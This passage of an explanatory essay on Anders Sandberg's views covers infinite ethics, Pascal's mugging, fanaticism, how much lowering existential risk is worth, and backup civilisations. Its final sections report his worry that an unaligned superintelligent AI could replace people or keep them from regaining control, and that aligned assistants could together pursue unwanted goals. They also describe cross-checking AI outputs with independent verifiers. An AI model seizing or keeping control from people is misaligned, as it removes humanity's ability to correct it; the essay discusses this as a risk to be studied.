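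The weights reproduce someone's choices between outcomes that are certain, but not between gambles. With *M* at 10, a 5% chance of one unit of A has an expected value of about 6, while a certain unit of B is worth 11. Someone who put A above everything else would still take the gamble. Sandberg and Manheim need much larger weights to cover gambles, along with a separate argument that probabilities below some minimum are meaningless.

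### Whether only accessible value matters

All of this applies only to the part of the universe we can reach. If the universe goes on forever beyond the horizon, its total value may still be infinite or undefined, and Bostrom's problem still applies unless there is a good reason to ignore the part we can't reach.

Sandberg and Manheim's reason is that a decision depends only on how the outcomes of the options differ. Whatever exists beyond the horizon will be the same whichever option we choose, so it gives us no reason to prefer one over another. Bostrom had already considered this reply, which he calls the causal approach. He imagines an endless line of people who are alternately happy and unhappy, and supposes that you can make one of them happier. On the causal approach, you should do so even though it doesn't make the world better, since the total value is undefined both before and after.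 Bostrom thinks this is awkward for people whose whole theory is about making the world better.

*Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023) describes a principle that avoids this difficulty. To compare two worlds, we subtract the value in one from the value in the other for each place (or person), then add up the differences.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
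| World X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 forever |
| World Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 forever |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 forever |

Each world's total value is infinite, but the differences between them add up to 1, so X is better. By the same method, making one person in Bostrom's line happier does improve the world. Tarsney and Wilkinson report that almost every serious proposal for comparing infinite worlds implies this principle.

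The principle that a change is an improvement if it is better for everyone conflicts with a strong form of impartiality, on which it never matters who has which life. Suppose there is one person for every whole number, positive and negative, and each person's welfare equals their number. If everyone's welfare rises by one, everyone is better off, so the second world should be better. But there is still exactly one person at each level of welfare, so this form of impartiality implies that the two worlds are equally good. The conflict can't arise with finitely many people. With infinitely many, one of the two principles has to be given up, and most philosophers who work on the problem keep the first.

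Knutzen's *Every History* raises some of the same tension. In an infinite universe, every physically possible finite history probably happens somewhere. If you help a woman called Ayumi, some of your duplicates elsewhere help her duplicates and others don't, and your choice doesn't change the proportions. Knutzen concludes that you can make a local difference but never a global one, and that any duty to promote value should therefore apply only to a limited part of the universe. Sandberg and Manheim reach much the same practical conclusion without giving up the idea that helping Ayumi makes things better. On either view, your help leaves her better off, and it would be strange to withhold it because of an overall pattern of value that neither of you will ever see.

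### Brains after the end of the universe

Some infinite value might lie in our own future instead of beyond the horizon. Even after the last black holes have evaporated, random fluctuations could very rarely assemble particles into a thinking brain, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. Given endless time, there would be infinitely many of these brains, and their experiences might matter.

Sandberg and Manheim write in one passage that it is impossible to affect these brains, and in another that our actions might affect them unpredictably. The second claim is easier to defend. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that even slight changes in gravity or electric fields could alter which brains appear. But as far as we know, a happy brain is equally likely to appear at any particular place and time whichever option we choose, so the probabilities cancel out of the comparison, just as the regions beyond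 the horizon do.

Sandberg and Manheim mention one exception as a caveat. A sufficiently drastic event, such as the collapse of the vacuum into a different state, might destroy space as we know it and prevent any such brains from forming. If people could ever cause or prevent such a collapse, they would decide whether infinitely many brains came into existence. This seems more than a caveat, because the accessible value would then be infinite. The claim that it is finite therefore needs a further assumption, either that nobody will ever have that choice or that Boltzmann brains don't matter.

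### Copies who choose as you do

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that our causal influence is probably finite, but thinks we may have infinite non-causal influence. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith (2022) imagines someone deciding whether to spend $5,000 on a donation that saves a life or on a family holiday. If the universe is infinite, it probably contains infinitely many people almost exactly like the donor, facing almost exactly the same choice. According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. Donating is strong evidence that the others donate too, so it counts as saving infinitely many lives.

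Sandberg and Manheim reply that such decision theories produce infinite value only if the universe contains infinitely many suitable people, and that the universe may be finite. They add that the main argument for these theories is that they lead to better results in certain situations, so it would be "a bit perverse" to use them to reject an ethics based on results.

The first reply is weak because an infinite universe is not an exotic idea. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* describes it as likely according to current physics. The second reply doesn't show that the theories are false. If one of them is true, our choices bear on distant places that no signal from here will ever reach, so accessible value isn't all that matters. The premise that only accessible value counts therefore depends on causal decision theory, in which an action's importance comes only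 from what it causes.

Even so, the infinitely many copies may not change what the donor should do. Adding up differences gives no answer, because there are infinitely many gains (lives) and losses (holidays), and the result depends on the order in which one adds them. Wilkinson discusses a method called expansionism that fixes the order. It starts at some point, adds up the value within a growing region of space and time, and ranks one option higher if it eventually stays ahead wherever the starting point is. Each donor's planet contains both a saved life and a lost holiday, so if a life is worth more than a holiday, donating should stay ahead in any large enough region and rank higher, as it would with a single donor. The simple version has a flaw, because the time between two events depends on how fast the observer is moving, but Wilkinson develops a version that avoids it.

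Manheim complained in the comments on Carlsmith's essay that the subject has "little relevance to actual decisions". He seems to be right about the donation. Tarsney and Wilkinson think the subject is also irrelevant to most everyday choices, such as what to have for breakfast, but they are less sure about choices that affect whether humanity survives. On some speculative theories, our distant descendants could create new universes or carry out infinitely many computations, so preventing extinction now would make an infinite population more likely. If everyone in that population were happy, raising its probability from 50% to 51% would clearly be an improvement, and the principle of adding up differences can be extended to give that answer. If the population contained infinitely many good lives and infinitely many terrible ones, the extended principle would give no answer, and perhaps neither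 option is better.

The infinite cases that are hardest to compare may be the ones longtermists care about most. Sandberg and Manheim assume current physics, so their argument doesn't cover these cases. How much weight to give the chance that current physics is wrong is a separate question.

### Measuring progress

If possible value were infinite, any finite achievement would be zero as a fraction of it. A civilisation that filled a thousand galaxies with happy people would be no closer to the maximum than one that still lived in caves. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that possible value is finite, and they see avoiding this problem as an advantage of their conclusion. With a finite maximum, however large, every improvement brings the world measurably closer to it, and moral progress is "meaningful" in that sense.

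Progress could still be meaningful without a maximum, because people can measure it from where they started. Abolishing slavery made the world better by a certain amount, whether or not there is a limit to how good the world could become. But some reasoning about the future needs a limit. When MacAskill supposes that a surviving future would be 10% as good as the best feasible one, he assumes that the best feasible future has a finite value, since 10% of infinity is still infinity.

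## Strange conclusions, common sense and existential risk

The last long segment of the episode is about how to balance weird philosophy with common sense. Expected value is a good test case because it starts as a sensible way to handle uncertainty but can lead to conclusions that hardly anyone would act on.

### The mugger's promise

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon and so offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will come back tomorrow and use magical powers to give him an enormous number of extra happy days. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion (10^−15) chance that the mugger is telling the truth, and the mugger promises 10^18 days. The expected value is then 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal names a smaller probability, the mugger can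 promise more days.

Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be has to accept fanaticism, the view that any chance of a large enough good, however tiny, can outweigh a modest good that is certain. Pascal could reply that bigger promises are harder to believe, but his probability would have to fall at least as fast as the promises grow. He would have to think a promise of 10^30 days at least a trillion times less credible than one of 10^18, and it is hard to see what could justify so much confidence.

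Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting the view is worse than accepting it. His main argument, with illustrative numbers, goes roughly like this. A 99% chance of saving a thousand lives is surely better than saving one life for certain. Having 99% of that chance of saving a million is better still, and so on. After about 2,300 such trades, the probability is down to one in ten billion and the number of lives is enormous. If every option is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. To avoid this conclusion, you have to either say that at some point no gain, however large, could make up for losing a hundredth of your chance, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

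The main reason to refuse is the conclusion itself. A fanatic would let a child drown for a slight enough chance of a large enough reward, and anyone willing to invent such a reward could exploit them. The whole decision also depends on probabilities that are guesses, which could be wrong by a factor of a million without anyone noticing. One can reasonably be more certain that Pascal should keep his wallet than that all 2,300 trades are improvements.

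### Robert's hundred billion dollars

Sandberg and Manheim argue that some probabilities are too small to matter, using the example of a man called Robert who can have either a dollar for certain or a chance of 100 billion dollars. He thinks the chance is 10^−100 and chooses the gamble anyway. His preference is strange but consistent, as long as he values the fortune about 10^100 times as much as the dollar.

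Sandberg and Manheim then ask what would convince Robert that he had won. His bank statement might show the money, but it could be a forgery or a mistake, and checking it twice adds almost nothing because the same error would fool him again. Suppose the bank, the newspapers and everyone he knows together provide evidence of 10^50 to 1 that he won. He started at a probability of 10^−100, so he ends up at about 10^−50 and should still conclude that something is wrong with the evidence. He could have worked this out in advance, so they think it would be absurd for him to give up a dollar for something he could never believe had happened.

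If Robert would believe the newspapers, he never really thought the chance was 10^−100. Sandberg gave 80,000 Hours a similar example with more ordinary odds. If he saw a little green man on his lawn, he would first suspect that he was going crazy and ask his friends whether they saw it too. If they all did, he would take aliens much more seriously, though he would still consider a prank. Evidence that strong can overcome a small probability, but not one as small as 10^−100.

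Still, a probability can be meaningful even if no evidence would convince you that the event had happened. Suppose Robert wins a bet if a fair coin lands heads 333 times in a row, which has a probability of about 10^−100. If he saw that happen, he would rightly conclude that someone had rigged the coin, but beforehand he would still be right to prefer a bet on 332 heads, which is twice as likely to win. Sandberg and Manheim accept that people can calculate with such numbers, so they must be claiming that such a small chance shouldn't outweigh a certain dollar, which a fanatic denies.

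Their general rule also sets the minimum probability far too low to help Pascal. They generously suppose that evidence could be as strong as about 10^(4.3 × 10^122) to one, where the first figure is the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe. The rule would ignore only probabilities too small for even that much evidence to overcome. Pascal's one in a quadrillion and Robert's 10^−100 are both far above that minimum. The rule may keep expected values finite in a finite universe, but it excludes almost no mugger's offer.

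### If physics is wrong

A more serious objection is that the argument for finite accessible value assumes current physics, and nobody should be certain that current physics is right. If you think there is a 0.1% chance that it is wrong in a way that allows infinite value, your expected value is infinite again. That isn't a tiny probability, since people insure their houses against smaller risks.

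This could distort almost any decision. The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that black holes create new universes. If there is any chance that he is right and that the new universes would be good, a fanatic might have to put all of civilisation's resources into making black holes.

Sandberg and Manheim write that the objection "cannot be refuted", though they give reasons to think the probability is small. New theories usually add to old ones instead of overturning them, and changes in physics have tended to reveal stricter limits. Relativity, for example, rules out motions that Newton's theory allowed. An endless civilisation would also need several separate parts of current physics to be wrong, including the accelerating expansion of space and the expected decay of matter. These are good reasons to lower the probability, but Sandberg and Manheim concede in their conclusion that any chance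 of error, however small, leads to an infinite expected value and makes comparison impossible, as in Pascal's wager.

They also question whether expected value should settle such a decision. Standard expected-value reasoning is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of 100 lives as equal to one life for certain. One argument for this is that luck evens out over many gambles. In their example, someone chooses between a certain $100 and a 60% chance of $200. The gamble is worth $120 on average but pays nothing 40% of the time. Over 100 rounds, someone who always gambled would have only about a 2% chance of ending up with less than the safe $10,000. This argument doesn't apply to a bet on the laws of physics, because nobody can repeat or hedge it.

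Some aversion to risk isn't enough, however, because even if you count only the square root of an outcome's value, an infinite outcome still counts infinitely. A ceiling on how much any outcome can count would help. If no outcome can count for more than a billion times as much as saving one life, a chance below one in a billion can never outweigh saving that life. The drawback is that, close to the ceiling, a future with ten times as many happy people counts as hardly any better. That may not trouble Sandberg much, since he already doubts that value grows in proportion to population.

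Their other suggestion is about moral uncertainty. One common approach treats moral theories like outcomes in a lottery and weights the stakes under each theory by the probability that it is true. A theory with infinite stakes then always outweighs the rest, even if you think it is almost certainly false. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have proposed a moral parliament instead, which treats theories as parties to a negotiation and gives more power to the more plausible ones. If you are 5% confident in a fanatical theory, it gets about 5% of the influence, however high its stakes.

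The parliament is a good model for balancing strange philosophy with common sense, because both are represented. But it doesn't solve the problem that physics raises. If every member maximised expected value, they would vote unanimously for creating black holes, because they disagree about ethics but not about the chance that Smolin is right. The parliament needs members who reject fanaticism to avoid this result, so it can't replace an argument against fanaticism.

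### What to do with a strange argument

When 80,000 Hours asked Sandberg how likely it was that we live in a computer simulation, he gave no number and said the idea wasn't much use for making decisions. If we knew what the simulation was for, we could try to please whoever was running it, but without that information we have no reason to act differently. He added that we can't conclude our future will be short, because the outside universe might have so much computing power that our whole cosmos is somebody's screen saver.

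One could object that we can still make guesses about the simulators despite our ignorance. Sandberg's position makes most sense if those guesses roughly cancel out. For every simulator who rewards kindness, one can imagine another who rewards cruelty, just as Pascal can imagine a second stranger who rewards people for keeping their wallets. A fanatic would reply that the guesses are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that when the stakes are large enough, even the slightest imbalance should determine what we do.

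Sandberg is similarly cautious about anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist when and where we do. He calls such arguments great starting points, but thinks any direct evidence should count for much more. He doesn't dismiss strange arguments, and has worked on several himself, but he is more willing to use them to raise questions than to decide what to do.

### Extinction risk without tiny odds

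Work on existential risk can look like another payment to the mugger. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it at a time. If each lives for a century, that makes 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

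in expectation, or a hundred million.

A chance of one in a hundred million is small, but it is 10^92 times as large as Robert's. It also matters even if we ignore future generations, because with about eight billion people alive, a reduction in risk of that size saves 80 of them in expectation.

The probability is this small only because Bostrom chose a very small reduction. If the risk of extinction this century were 10%, and governments together could reduce it to 9%, they would save 80 million living people in expectation. Each official or researcher might contribute only a little, but the same is true of most large public projects, including vaccination campaigns, which people don't consider fanatical.

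It is harder to say where the probabilities come from. Nobody can measure a change of 10^−8 in the risk of extinction, and a project meant to lower the risk by that much could easily raise it instead. But people can at least examine how a laboratory safety rule is supposed to work, which they can't do with the mugger's powers.

### One extra century

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), one that applies even if the probabilities are ordinary. People who think extinction is likely this century often also think that preventing it would secure an enormous future. Thorstad points out that these beliefs don't fit together well, because if the risk stays high, humanity will probably die out soon anyway.

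Suppose the risk is 10% in every century. The chance of surviving the first century is 0.9, the chance of surviving two is 0.9², and so on, so the expected number of centuries that humanity survives is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9.

If someone removed this century's risk entirely, humanity would be certain to survive this century and could expect nine more, for a total of ten. That adds only one expected century, and the gain is the same for any constant risk. At 1% per century, the total rises from 99 to 100.

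At a constant 10% risk per century, humanity has almost no chance of lasting the billion years that Bostrom's calculation assumes. If it survived this century, it would last ten centuries on average, counting this one. With his population of a billion, that comes to 10^10 lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 lives instead of a hundred million. That may still be worth doing, but it would no longer be far more valuable than every other good cause.

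The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. If humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards, surviving this century is worth far more. The table shows how much more, assuming a 10% risk this century in every case.

| Risk in later centuries | Expected centuries now | If this century were safe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% forever | 9 | 10 | 1 |
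| 1% forever | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| One in a million forever | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% for 49 more centuries, then one in a million | about 5,160 | about 5,740 | about 570 |

The gain is astronomical only if the risk falls far and soon. Sandberg's optimism already assumes something like this. He offhandedly gave humanity a 90% chance of reaching the stars, but at a risk of 10% per century, its chance of surviving long enough would drop below 90% if getting there took more than a century. However, he found a constant risk of collapse in his data on past civilisations, which is the pattern Thorstad assumes, although a civilisation can collapse without humanity coming close to extinction.

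### Backup civilisations

Sandberg expects the risk to fall because humanity could spread out. He told 80,000 Hours that if civilisations collapse from bad luck, the best protection is to have several. When one crashes, the others "shake their heads, pick up the pieces, and resettle that part of space". If six settlements each had an independent 10% risk of dying out in a given century, the chance of losing all six would be 0.1^6, or one in a million.

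But the settlements would need to be self-sufficient and their risks independent. If there were also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that destroyed all of them at once, the total risk could never fall below 1%, however many settlements there were. Making this century safe would then add about ten centuries instead of 100,000.

Distance between settlements should make many disasters independent of one another. Sandberg thinks war becomes harder over interstellar distances, because an attacker sees a target only where it was years ago, and a spacecraft that moves randomly is almost impossible to hit. Even a collapse of the vacuum couldn't destroy everything once expanding space had carried some settlements far enough away. He worries more about computer viruses and "very clever memes", which could spread through the channels settlements use to communicate.

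In unNatural Selection's *Intelligence Eats Reality*, recorded after Sandberg's time at Oxford ended in 2024, he calls space settlement an insurance policy but says it isn't a solution to the risks themselves. He says a colony on Mars or the Moon might survive an asteroid, a nuclear war or a pandemic. He doesn't list AI among these disasters, and a hostile AI that could build spacecraft might be able to follow the settlers.

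Spreading out could also do harm. Sandberg notes that turning millions of planets into jungles would probably create a great deal of animal suffering. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering might want humanity to expand only enough to be safe. Thorstad measures the future in centuries of equal value, so his argument leaves this question open.

### Why AI worries Sandberg most

Sandberg told unNatural Selection that natural hazards are unlikely to kill everyone. Large asteroid impacts are very rare, and even a supervolcano would probably leave survivors. He considers engineered pandemics and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals don't match human values, more dangerous. People create both risks, so they can also choose to manage them.

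Engineered viruses worry Sandberg because a few skilled people could make one much worse than anything in nature, and a single laboratory accident could affect the whole world. But survivors of a pandemic could rebuild, whereas unaligned AI looks like a permanent risk, so he ranks it first. A superintelligent system that didn't care about people might replace them or keep them from ever regaining control. It could do so without hating anyone, just as construction workers don't hate the ants they pave over. A planet covered in solar panels and computers might be very efficient without being what humans want. He also thinks developers put far more resources into making AI capable than into safety.

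In July 2025, he gave a somewhat different warning on the Future of Life Institute podcast. Even if AI is fairly safe, he said, it might "shake the world apart at the seams" by making people better at doing things without making them better at coordinating. He still considered a single runaway superintelligence possible, but thought the real threat was a failure to coordinate, as in his story of helpful assistants that together end up pursuing nickel. The two warnings overlap, because the assistants form an unaligned system even though each is aligned with its user.

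Sandberg also gives less exotic examples. If everyone had cheap AI lawyers, dishonest people could sue everybody, and everybody else would need one to defend themselves. If humanity used 100 times as much energy as it does now, the waste heat would warm the Earth by about one degree, even if the energy were clean. No single data centre would make a noticeable difference, so each owner would have a reason to keep building.

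People already have tools for such problems. In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, a Foresight Institute talk which shares its title with his book, Sandberg describes laws and institutions, from queues to markets, as ways for people with limited minds to live together in peace and prosperity. Cultures developed these tools over a long time, and software could take over much of their work. When 80,000 Hours asked about the book, he said that even if AI were aligned well enough for humanity to survive, there would be new problems, because a society run by software might be more effective but less pleasant to live in.

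He hopes that AI can at least become reliable. He told Docker in 2025 that one can combine several unreliable systems into a much more reliable one if their error rate is low enough. If three AI systems are each wrong 10% of the time and the majority decides, the group is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but if each is wrong 60% of the time, the group is wrong about 65% of the time. As with the backup civilisations, the calculation assumes that failures are independent, and systems trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes. Sandberg would therefore use different kinds of checks, such as running an AI's proof through a proof checker, or asking a second AI whether a video is fake without telling it the original question.

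Such checks can show whether a particular answer is right, but not whether millions of sensible decisions add up to something people want. For that, Sandberg thinks AI would have to be aligned with civilisation as a whole as well as with its individual users. He calls this "tremendously hard", because people don't fully understand even existing human institutions.
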